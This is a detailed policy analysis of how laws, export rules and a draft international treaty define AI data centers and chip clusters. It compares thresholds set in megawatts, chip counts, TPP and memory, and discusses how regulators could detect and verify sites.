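### Thresholds in megawatts and their purposes

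Laws and proposals use thresholds from half a megawatt to 100:

- **0.5 MW:** The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to publish data on their energy use.
- **1 MW:** A British cybersecurity bill, introduced in November 2025, gives security duties to data centers of this size, or of 10 MW if they serve only their owner.
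- **20 MW:** S. 4214, the U.S. Senate bill that would halt construction of AI data centers, combines this figure with a test of rack power or liquid cooling.
- **50 MW:** The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the US transmission grid, suggested this as the size of a "large load" in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026).
- **75 MW:** A Texas law of 2025, Senate Bill 6, lets the grid operator cut the supply of new customers this large in an emergency.
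- **100 MW:** President Trump's order of July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), offers faster permits and financial support to sites that need more than this much new load for AI.

FERC's figure concerns who needs new power lines and who pays for them. FERC addressed its order to PJM, a grid operator that expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of them. A steelworks that draws 50 MW strains the grid as much as an AI site that draws the same amount, so FERC's definition covers any new commercial or industrial customer. Thresholds vary even for this one purpose. According to the Compute Law Blog's *Large load grid connection and study agreements for AI data centers*, the Energy Department proposed 20 MW, while regional grid operators use thresholds from 10 to 75 MW.

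The July 2025 order does mention AI, but its threshold determines who gets help, so developers want to be above it, whereas under S. 4214 they would want to be below the threshold. Loose wording such as "dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation" therefore works in the order, because developers who want the benefits will volunteer the evidence. If a licensing law used the same wording, owners could argue that their load was not really dedicated to AI.

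An earlier order, which President Biden signed in January 2025, set no megawatt threshold for data centers. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) offered to lease federal land for "frontier AI data centers". It defined these as sites able to develop, "within a reasonable time frame", a model that roughly matches or beats the state of the art. This definition tracks AI capability more closely than a megawatt threshold does, and it never needs updating. But a reasonable time frame could be a month or a year, and nobody can tell which from a list of a site's hardware. The vagueness mattered little while officials were choosing among companies that wanted a lease. Trump's July order revoked the Biden order.

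### What counts as a megawatt

A site's IT load is the electricity its computing equipment draws, and its facility load also includes cooling, lighting and losses in power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility load divided by the IT load. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

Suppose two sites each have 16 MW of IT load, with identical chips:

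16 MW × 1.2 = 19.2 MW of facility load

16 MW × 1.4 = 22.4 MW of facility load

If the 20 MW threshold in S. 4214 refers to facility load, only the less efficient site exceeds it. The bill uses the phrase "maximum rated power capacity or total peak power load" but does not specify which equipment to include. Facility load is the more natural reading because the bill defines a data center as all the buildings and equipment on the site. The European and British thresholds use IT load, which tracks computing more closely.

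Lawmakers must also choose whether to measure the power a site could draw or the power it actually draws. A 25 MW site that averages 70 percent of its capacity draws 17.5 MW, so it would fall below a 20 MW threshold based on average use but exceed one based on capacity. S. 4214 sensibly uses the maximum, because an owner can't lower it by using the site less for a month. The 2023 order used theoretical peak speed for much the same reason.

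Contracted capacity, the most that a utility has agreed to supply, is easy to check in the contract. But large sites open in stages, so a site may contract for power years before it installs the chips that will use it. Contracted capacity also leaves out electricity the site generates itself. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) projects that on-site generation will supply 20 percent of the electricity for US AI data centers by 2030, mostly from gas turbines. FERC's suggested definition excludes sites that share a grid connection with a power plant, because FERC is dealing with those separately. A law on AI clusters that used this definition would exclude some of the largest sites.

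The July 2025 order counts only new load. A site that already draws 300 MW and adds 90 MW for AI does not meet its definition of a data center project, while a new 101 MW site does. Counting only new load makes sense for a rule about construction permits but not for a list of the largest clusters.

### From chips to megawatts and back

The 2023 order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second took about 101,100 H100s at 16 bits. Nvidia's standard server holds eight H100s and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, such as the network, and then applies the PUE:

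101,100 × 1.275 kW = 129 MW for the servers

129 MW × 1.14 = 147 MW of IT load

147 MW × 1.2 = 176 MW of facility load

With a PUE of 1.4, the facility load would be 206 MW. The same steps in reverse give the number of H100s that a 100 MW facility can run:

100 MW ÷ 1.2 ÷ 1.14 = 73.1 MW for the servers

73,100 kW ÷ 1.275 kW = 57,300 H100s

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data center industry, calculated that a 20 MW site could host about 16,000 H100s. Pilz and Heim described this estimate as simplified because it assumes the servers use all the electricity. Including the overheads Epoch AI uses lowers the number to about 11,500.

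The next table repeats the calculation for newer chips. The Blackwell figures use Microsoft's figure of 140 kilowatts per 72-chip rack, and the Rubin figures use Nvidia's specification of 40,000 chips for a 100-megawatt site.

| Chip | Chips in a 100 MW facility | Peak at 16 bits | Peak at 8 bits | Facility load needed for 10^20 at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 57,300 | 0.57 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^20 | 176 MW |
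| Blackwell | 37,600 | 0.94 × 10^20 | 1.9 × 10^20 | 106 MW |
| Rubin | 40,000 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 7.0 × 10^20 | 63 MW |

The Rubin row probably understates the power needed. After accounting for Epoch AI's overheads, Nvidia's specification leaves about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. That is slightly less than a Blackwell chip gets in Microsoft's racks, which seems low for a much faster chip. Nvidia may be assuming a more efficient building or counting only IT load.

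Even so, 100 MW now supports nearly three times as much computing as it did in 2023 at 16 bits, and about six times as much at 8 bits. At 8 bits, a Rubin cluster would reach the order's threshold with 14 MW, too little to meet the power test in S. 4214. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that one site's power will rise by two-thirds by late 2028, while its computing capacity will grow by a factor of 4.5 as Google installs newer chips.

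If a certain amount of computing is dangerous in itself, officials would have to keep lowering a megawatt threshold to cover it as chips become more efficient. But if the law is meant to cover only the largest sites of the day, a megawatt threshold stays suitable for longer than one set in operations per second. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes fewer chips with each generation, so that threshold covers smaller and smaller sites. A 100 MW threshold continues to cover sites of roughly the same physical size and cost, though officials will still need to raise it if the largest sites keep growing.

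### What outsiders can see

The main advantage of using megawatts is that a regulator can check a facility's power draw without relying on the owner's figures. Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. It estimates the IT load from the cooling equipment by counting the units and their fans.

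Epoch AI's cooling model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from the seven cooling towers at one Google building in Omaha, which almost exactly matched a permit. Where Epoch AI had another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of it. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned it partly on the same data.

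Permits can also help in estimating a facility's power draw. Backup diesel generators pollute, so owners usually need an air quality permit that lists how many they will install and how powerful they are. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak load, though less often at the largest AI sites. Permits and satellite images of newly cleared land can also reveal a site before any chips arrive. This matters for a licensing law because refusing permission is much easier before the owner has spent billions of dollars.

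The method can produce large errors. Epoch AI first estimated Microsoft's Wisconsin site at an implausible 1.5 gigawatts because it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that by December 3, 2026 its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Part of the gap is deliberate, because the database focuses on large sites that opened in 2024 or later.

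A government could get better data on power draw from utilities, which meter their customers. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026) describes US data collection on the electricity use of individual data centers as "nascent and insufficient".

### How small a site can outsiders find?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that sites whose owners aren't hiding them are mostly detectable by outsiders down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10 MW, and much harder to find below that.

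A 10 MW site stands out mostly because of its cooling. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW, yet the site might cover just 2,000 square meters. In the US, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual.

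A 1 MW site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 0.1 MW cluster, about 100 H100-equivalents, fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

The evidence for the 10 MW figure comes from Joshua Clymer's classifier, a program that identifies data centers. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are very little evidence, and none was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure relies on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies or more determined researchers might find smaller sites.

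The figure of 10 MW should also last longer than the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents, because a site's heat, not its computing capacity, makes it detectable. The two were never quite equal, since 10,000 H100s draw about 17 MW using Epoch AI's overhead figures. By Nvidia's specification, a 10 MW site can now hold 4,000 Rubin chips, equivalent to about 16,000 H100s at 16 bits or 35,000 at 8 bits. The amount of computing a site can hold without being easy to detect therefore grows with each chip generation.

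A regulator who found every site above 10 MW would still have to check them. Pilz and Heim estimated, with 70 percent confidence, that there were 335 to 1,325 such data centers worldwide in 2023. That range is the sum of their separate ranges for sites above 100 MW (110 to 225) and sites between 10 and 100 MW (225 to 1,100). Adding the low ends and the high ends makes it wider than a true 70 percent interval, unless both estimates are wrong in the same direction. They expected their counts to miss many data centers, especially in China and among those that companies run for themselves, and the industry has built a great deal since.

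Still, a national agency could manage a list of about a thousand sites, and an international one could do so more easily. At 0.1 MW, Pilz and Heim's estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers, which inspectors would have to distinguish from millions of ordinary buildings with similar power draw.

### Power does not identify AI

Power draw does little to distinguish AI facilities from others that run day and night. Unlike offices, data centers draw steady power around the clock, but so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The average of 75 MW per site is well above the thresholds in S. 4214 and FERC's order, and the largest mines reach 500 MW.

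Satellites can help distinguish data centers from factories, but they are much less useful for distinguishing one kind of data center from another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) considers satellite images unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Thermal images have a similar problem. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes one that shows heat from a large bitcoin mine's cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards, all of which an AI site also has.

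Ordinary cloud computing is the hardest case, because AI and other work often share a building. Pilz and Heim found that the industry did not sort data centers into AI and non-AI, and that only a small fraction of those above 10 MW probably held a considerable AI cluster. That fraction has surely grown since 2023, but mixed sites remain common. The July 2025 order tries to count only the load dedicated to AI, but a utility's meter can't separate that load from the rest.

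### Do dense racks and liquid cooling repair this?

S. 4214 adds a second test to its 20 MW threshold. The site must be designed or equipped to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack, or to cool its hardware with liquid, either by piping the liquid to individual components or by submerging them in it.

AI chips need short, fast connections, so they sit close together and produce a lot of heat in a small space. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), air cooling alone becomes impractical beyond roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, a level now common in AI clusters. Microsoft's racks, at 140 kilowatts, draw seven times the bill's figure of 20. Even two of Nvidia's older H100 servers in one rack draw 20.4 kilowatts, just above that figure.

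The table applies both tests to sites that draw more than 20 MW.

| Site | Dense rack or liquid cooling? | Does it meet both tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI training site | Both | Yes |
| Smelter or paper mill | Neither | No |
| Cryptocurrency mine with air cooling | Unclear, because the machines often sit on open shelves | Depends on the meaning of "server rack" |
| Cryptocurrency mine with submerged machines | Liquid cooling | Yes |
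| Scientific supercomputer | Usually both | Yes |
| Cloud data center with a few dense racks | Dense racks | Yes |

The extra tests therefore exclude heavy industry and some cryptocurrency mines, but few cloud data centers. One test is whether the site can deliver 20 kilowatts to "a single server rack", so one such rack could bring under the bill a whole data center that otherwise hosts email and web pages. A better test would require dense racks to account for most of the site's IT load.

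The bill also covers any site whose owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", regardless of its power draw, size or cooling. The physical tests therefore can't exclude a small site that meets this criterion. But the bill doesn't define "at scale", and officials would need to know what the chips were being used for.

A test of rack power would also be harder to verify remotely than a test of total facility power. Satellite images can show chillers on a roof, but not how much electricity reaches each rack or whether the chips are liquid-cooled. Officials would need building plans or an inspection.

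These tests will probably also become less selective. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* describes liquid cooling as becoming standard for AI, and *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) cites a forecast that an Nvidia rack due in the second half of 2027 will draw 600 kilowatts. As owners prepare general-purpose data centers for such equipment, more of these facilities will pass a 20-kilowatt test without being used to train large models.

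Xie and colleagues compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centers and found 181 with site-level evidence of AI hardware or AI-specific design. They then trained a model to find combinations of power capacity, rack density, cooling and other features common among these sites. They scored each resulting rule by dividing the share of known AI sites among the data centers it selected by the share in the whole test group. A score above one means that the rule finds known AI sites more often than random selection would.

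That is a fairly low bar for a law. If 2 percent of all data centers had known AI hardware and a rule selected a group in which 20 percent did, the rule would score 10, yet four-fifths of the selected sites would have no known AI hardware. Some of those might well be undocumented AI sites, so Xie and colleagues treat missing evidence as unresolved. They present their model as a screen, not a yes-or-no classifier. They did not test S. 4214's exact figures, so the number of sites the bill would wrongly include remains unknown.

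Their projections offer some support for using a high power threshold alone. By 2030 they expect 391 AI-oriented sites, 4 percent of the total, to have 29 percent of data center power capacity. That works out to an average of about 124 MW per AI site and about 12 MW per other site. Part of this gap comes from the method, since the model used power capacity to identify AI sites. But it suggests that a 100 MW threshold would exclude most ordinary data centers without any test of racks or cooling, and leave mainly AI sites, the biggest cloud campuses and the largest cryptocurrency mines.

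Such a high threshold would miss many capable clusters. A 90 MW site full of Rubin chips would have a peak of about 1.4 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, more than the 2023 order's threshold. A lower threshold of 20 MW would catch it, along with many sites that have nothing to do with AI. That may be acceptable for a reporting rule, because each owner could resolve any doubt by telling the regulator which chips the site contains.

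## Number of chips and their combined performance

If owners have to tell a regulator which chips a site contains, a law could set its threshold as a number of chips. The European Commission describes its planned AI gigafactories, which are very large, partly publicly funded sites, as having about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. A chip count is easy to understand, and an inspector can check it against delivery notes or by walking along the racks.

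But chips differ too much in speed for a chip count to work as a limit. At 16 bits, 100,000 of Nvidia's A100s have a theoretical peak of 0.3 × 10^20 operations per second, while the same number of Rubin chips reaches 4 × 10^20. A law covering sites with at least 100,000 chips would include the A100 site but leave out a site with 90,000 Rubin chips, even though the Rubin site is more than eleven times as fast. This isn't a problem for the Commission's figure, because it describes what the EU wants to build, and nobody gains by filling a gigafactory with old chips.

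It isn't always obvious what counts as one chip, either. A Blackwell chip is two large pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia first announced its Rubin rack as the NVL144, counting the pieces, and later renamed it the NVL72, counting the packages. The experts who considered counting processors for export controls in the 1990s had much the same problem.

Plain counts do work for comparing quantities of the same product, because every unit has the same speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get a license to sell certain AI chips to China. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau don't exceed half the number the maker has shipped to US customers.

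### H100-equivalents and TPP

A weighted count multiplies the number of chips of each type by that type's speed relative to a reference chip. The usual reference is the H100, so the unit is the H100-equivalent. At 16 bits, an A100 counts as 312 ÷ 989 = 0.32 of an H100, and a Rubin chip counts as 4,000 ÷ 989 = 4.0.

US export controls use a different weight, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length of the numbers

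The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. An H100 performs 494.5 trillion such steps per second at 16 bits, or 989 trillion operations, without sparsity:

989 × 16 = 15,824

Multiplying by the bit length partly offsets the number-format problem that made the 2023 order's threshold vague. If a chip is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, its TPP is the same in both formats. If the formats give different scores, the export rules use the highest. The table lists TPP calculated from Nvidia's peak speeds without sparsity.

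| Chip | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | Not listed |
| Blackwell | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

For the H100 and Blackwell, TPP solves the problem almost perfectly. It works less well for the two newer chips because Nvidia sped up the short formats more than the 16-bit format. Using the highest score at least gives everyone the same figure for Rubin, but a developer who trains at 16 bits gets less than half the performance the score implies.

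The choice between the two weights can decide whether a site is above a threshold. Suppose a site has 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H100s and 10,000 Rubin chips. At 16 bits its theoretical peak is 0.53 × 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 53,600 H100s and roughly half of the order's threshold. Its total TPP, using each chip's highest score, is:

10,000 × (4,992 + 15,824 + 140,000) ≈ 1.6 billion

That equals about 101,600 H100s, just enough to reach the order's threshold.

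TPP also weights a 4-bit operation at a quarter of a 16-bit one. This weighting is better suited to measuring how much data a chip processes than how quickly it can train a model. If developers learn to train equally good models with 4-bit numbers, a Blackwell chip could train them up to four times as fast as at 16 bits, with no change in its TPP. A TPP threshold would then cover the same chips as before, even though they had become much more useful for training.

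### The US export rule of November 2026

Since November 19, 2026, US export controls have used TPP to measure the computing power a data center supplies, as well as to rate individual chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop companies from renting chips abroad that they would need a license to buy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that its export regulations did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014.

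The new rule still regulates the movement of chips, but the license now depends on how the chips will be used. A supplier needs a license to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data center if it knows that the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to certain foreign customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

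The threshold measures the computing power that these customers can use, rather than the size of the data center. This is easy to miss in short summaries. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), for example, describes a license requirement for data centers serving Chinese companies and then gives the figure. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) makes clear that the threshold applies to access. A site with 100,000 H100s is below the threshold if it rents 500 of them to a Chinese company, while a site with 1,000 H100s is above it if it rents all of them to Chinese companies.

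The introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity" in one place and to computing power for "companies" in another. The difference matters if a data center rents 500 H100s, or 7.9 million TPP, to each of ten Chinese companies. Each customer is below the threshold, but together they have 79 million TPP. The word "aggregate" in the threshold favors adding them up. So does the purpose of the rule, since ten customers could be working for the same parent company.

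Morrison Foerster explains that the 12 million TPP can be at one data center or spread across "linked data centers", which are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". The definition sets no minimum network speed or maximum distance, so a big cloud company's data centers worldwide might well qualify. A definition this broad would have made BIS's 2024 reporting draft almost useless, but it is less of a problem here because only the computing power that goes to the listed customers counts toward the total.

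The definition of linked data centers leaves a different gap. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated providers, all of them below the threshold. If it then used a method such as Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo to train one model on all of the chips, the providers might not know that their chips were being used together. BIS may have to decide whether a customer's own software could turn unrelated data centers into linked ones. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how sites are added together as key issues for comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

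### How small 12 million TPP is

The export threshold is far lower than the one in the 2023 order:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 H100s

10^20 operations per second = 100,000,000 trillion per second

100,000,000 × 16 = 1.6 billion TPP

1.6 billion ÷ 12 million ≈ 133

The order's threshold was therefore about 133 times the export threshold, if its operations are 16-bit. At 8 bits it would be 0.8 billion TPP, and at 4 bits 0.4 billion, still 33 times the export threshold.

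With newer hardware, it takes 300 Blackwell chips or 86 Rubin chips to reach the threshold of 12 million TPP. A rack of 72 Rubin chips has 10.1 million TPP, so a data center could rent one rack to Chinese customers without reaching the threshold, but two racks would exceed it.

BIS says the rule covers levels of computing power that customers could use for "training or running of advanced SI models". (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which the agency now uses instead of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order.) The figure fits running models better than training them. At 16 bits and 40 percent utilization, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the 2023 order's threshold for models. They could perform 10^24 operations in about 39 days, which is enough to train a useful model but far less than a frontier model needs. They can, however, answer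 many questions with a model already trained elsewhere.

TPP measures speed, so the 12 million figure alone doesn't account for how long a customer uses the chips. A company that rents 800 H100s for an hour exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for a year stays below it and does more than 7,000 times as much work. A limit on chip-hours would suit rented computing better, but a supplier has to decide whether it needs a license before shipping the chips, when nobody has used them yet.

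The rule also contains an exemption that depends on how the chips are used, not just how many there are. It doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in online shops. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the customer must use the computing power exclusively for this purpose, and reporting duties apply. Identical sets of chips can therefore have a different legal status. If a customer switches from recommending products to training a language model, the data center may need a license for chips it installed years earlier.

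### The covered chip cluster

A much lower threshold appears in a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, the nonprofit that asked BIS to collect fuller inventories of clusters in 2024. Their treaty would keep every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility under international monitoring. A cluster is covered if it exceeds either of these limits:

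- **Computing power:** 16 H100-equivalents, which is 15,824 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 253,184 TPP.
- **Memory:** 1,280 gigabytes on the AI chips themselves, as much as 16 H100s have.

The chips count together if any one of the following is true:

- They are physically in the same place.
- The links between separate machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- Someone has networked them to perform workloads together.

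The treaty's examples of clusters above the limit include a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips, and three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. Two such servers would be exactly at the limit, not above it. Their sixteen H100s would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is this low because the treaty aims to make large training runs impractical on any hardware that inspectors don't monitor.

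The main structural weakness of the 2023 order is that an owner could escape it by failing any one condition. Scher and colleagues avoid this in their treaty, which an owner can escape only by failing all three tests. An owner who moves the machines to different cities is still covered if fast links join them, or if the links are slow but the machines work on the same task. Google DeepMind trained one model across four regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The machines in those regions would count as one cluster under the third test, even if they didn't under the second.

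The second test also solves the problem of the thousand slow cables, because it adds up the speeds of the links instead of checking each one separately. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so the threshold should rarely affect ordinary people.

The first test is the most likely to produce strange results, because it doesn't require the machines to be connected. Three unrelated companies that each keep one H100 server in a shared building would together have a covered cluster. An internet café might have one too, because Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300, so 48 of them in one room would exceed the limit. The treaty's definition of an AI chip includes graphics processors and any other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is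 no clear line between AI chips and other chips, and prefer to rely on total computing power.

The treaty's wording also needs some repairs. It covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limits, and "any set of AI chips", read literally, includes 17 H100s in 17 different countries. This can't be the intention, because the rest of the treaty allows small groups of chips to remain unmonitored as long as nobody combines them. The text also refers to "effective" computing capacity, although the figure is calculated from theoretical peak performance.

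The treaty defines an H100-equivalent as either 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 15,824 TPP. These measures agree for an H100 but not for Rubin. It takes four Rubin chips to exceed the limit by the first measure, but only two by the second if officials use the highest TPP. The figure 15,824 is also easy to misread, because 989 × 16 gives both the TPP of one H100 and the combined speed of sixteen H100s in trillions of operations per second.

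The treaty counts operations differently for training runs and for clusters. An 8-bit operation counts in full toward the limits on training runs, but half as much as a 16-bit operation in TPP, which measures a cluster's capacity. A cluster at the limit of 253,184 TPP, running at 8 bits and 50 percent utilization, could perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days, enough for the treaty's monitoring of training to begin. With chips that keep the same TPP at 4 bits, such as Blackwell, it would need 3.7 days. Developers who train using numbers with fewer bits could therefore reach the treaty's training limits sooner without increasing their cluster's TPP.

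### Why count memory?

Scher and colleagues consider memory less important than speed but include it to prevent people from secretly training a model across many small groups of chips. In methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo, each group holds a complete copy of the model, so limiting a group's memory also limits the model's size.

Standard training methods need roughly 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, to store the parameter itself, its gradient and some running averages. On that basis, the treaty's memory limit corresponds to:

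1,280 × 10^9 bytes ÷ 16 bytes ≈ 80 billion parameters

In practice the number would be lower, because the chips also have to store intermediate results. To train a larger model, the owner would have to divide each copy among several groups, and slow links between the groups would make this very inefficient.

The memory limit matters most for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. The table shows how many chips of one type it takes to exceed each limit.

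| Chip | Memory per chip | Speed at 16 bits | Highest TPP | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 17 chips | 17 | 17 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 17 | 17 | 10 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 288 GB | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 76 percent more memory, so without the memory limit, 16 H200s could train a considerably larger model than 16 H100s. The memory limit makes no difference for Rubin chips, because they exceed the limit on computing power first.

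One advantage of gigabytes is that they don't depend on the number format. But an owner can get around a memory limit to some extent by training with shorter numbers, or by moving part of the data to the server's ordinary memory, which the treaty doesn't count. Either way, the owner can train a larger model on the same chips.

The limit could also affect people the treaty is meant to leave alone. Apple has sold its Mac Studio desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes of memory that the graphics processor can use. If that counts as memory on an AI chip, three of these computers on one desk would form a covered cluster, even though they would be much slower than 16 H100s and sell for a small fraction of the price. Defining a covered cluster by a minimum speed as well as by memory would solve this.

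The US chip rule of January 2026 also sets a memory threshold, but for how fast a chip can read from memory rather than how much the memory holds. This speed matters especially for running models. The US government will consider an application to sell a chip to China on its merits, rather than probably refuse it, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions.

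The two conditions are also harder to get around than the ones BIS used in 2022, which Nvidia avoided by slowing only its chips' connections. A chip must now stay below both limits to get the easier treatment.

### Purchase records

A major practical advantage of counting chips is that governments can check what owners report against manufacturers' sales records. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues. A government could get much of the information it needs from these and a few other companies. Unlike a cluster's wiring, which an owner can change in an afternoon, a purchase of 10,000 chips would be hard to hide because the manufacturer would have a record of the sale.

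The draft treaty relies heavily on such records. Each country would have 120 days to draw up a register of its covered clusters, listing the chips' location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so an owner could not write off working chips and use them elsewhere.

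Scher and colleagues want countries to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, but they don't propose registering every chip. They expect few such chips to remain unaccounted for once all the clusters are registered. In a 2024 proposal for a national registry, Chaudhry was more cautious about resold chips.

Sales records show who bought the chips, but not which ones form a cluster. A company with 100,000 H100s might keep them on one campus or in 50 cities. A chip count therefore also needs a rule about location or networks, such as the linked data centers in the export rule or the three tests in the treaty. Sales records are also of limited use for the November export rule, which depends on how much computing power a data center supplies to particular customers. That information is in the data center's rental contracts.

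Some companies design their own chips instead of buying them, as Google does with its TPUs and Amazon with its Trainium chips, so the factories that make these chips may have the best records of them. A regulator would also have less independent information about their speed, since a company has little reason to publish a data sheet for a chip that only its own engineers use.

### Keeping the weights current

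Someone has to decide how much each new chip counts. In the draft treaty, a technical body would propose changes to the definitions. That body's head could change the size limit for covered clusters immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto any change. The veto would make the definition hard for one country to manipulate, but also hard to update if the two disagree.

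The January 2026 chip rule shows how officials can check a chip's stated performance. The exporter has to state each chip's total processing performance (TPP), memory speed, memory capacity, connection speed and peak power consumption, and explain any changes to the specifications since the product's launch. An independent US laboratory then tests a sample from every shipment. The laboratory chooses the sample itself and can't have any financial interest in the companies involved. A law on clusters could reuse the results, since a test of one H200 is valid for every site that has that chip.

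A formula such as TPP gives a new chip a weight as soon as its speed is known, so officials don't have to publish anything first. A published list of weights can reflect how people use the chips, including which number formats they train in, but a new chip has no weight until it is added to the list. It is probably most sensible to apply the formula by default and let the regulator replace the result for particular chips.

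Any such replacement can immediately change the legal size of existing sites. An owner with 20,000 Rubin chips has about 81,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits, below the 101,100 needed to reach the 2023 order's threshold. If most developers started to train at 8 bits and the regulator switched to the highest TPP for that reason, the same site would have about 177,000. The owner would then need to file a report or apply for a license without having bought any more chips. A law that lets officials update the weights should therefore give existing owners time to comply, as the November export rule does by allowing data centers 90 days to obtain a license.

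## The same sites under each definition

All the definitions described so far would cover the largest AI campuses of 2026. They give different answers for smaller sites, older chips and computers that do something other than AI. Five of them are enough to show where the answers differ:

- Executive Order 14110: one data center, links over 100 Gbit/s, and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second.
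- BIS's 2024 draft: links over 300 Gbit/s and a peak above 10^20 without sparsity, in any location.
- S. 4214: AI models "at scale", or more than 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling.
- A 100 MW line: at least 100 MW of facility load, whatever the site does.
- A 100,000-chip line: at least 100,000 H100-equivalents on one site, counted at 8 bits.

The table applies each definition to five invented sites and nine real ones. Owners rarely publish their network speeds, so the table assumes 400 Gbit/s ports except where stated. It also ignores national borders. Most figures for the real sites are estimates by Epoch AI. The figures for Colossus, a Memphis site that belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI, come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 500 systems.

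| Site | Order | BIS draft | S. 4214 | 100 MW | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 H100s in one building | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| Four linked buildings on one campus, 30,000 H100s each | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 11,000 Blackwell chips in one building | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| Cryptocurrency mine drawing 100 MW | No | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
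| 45,000 Blackwell chips that only run finished models, with 200 Gbit/s ports | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
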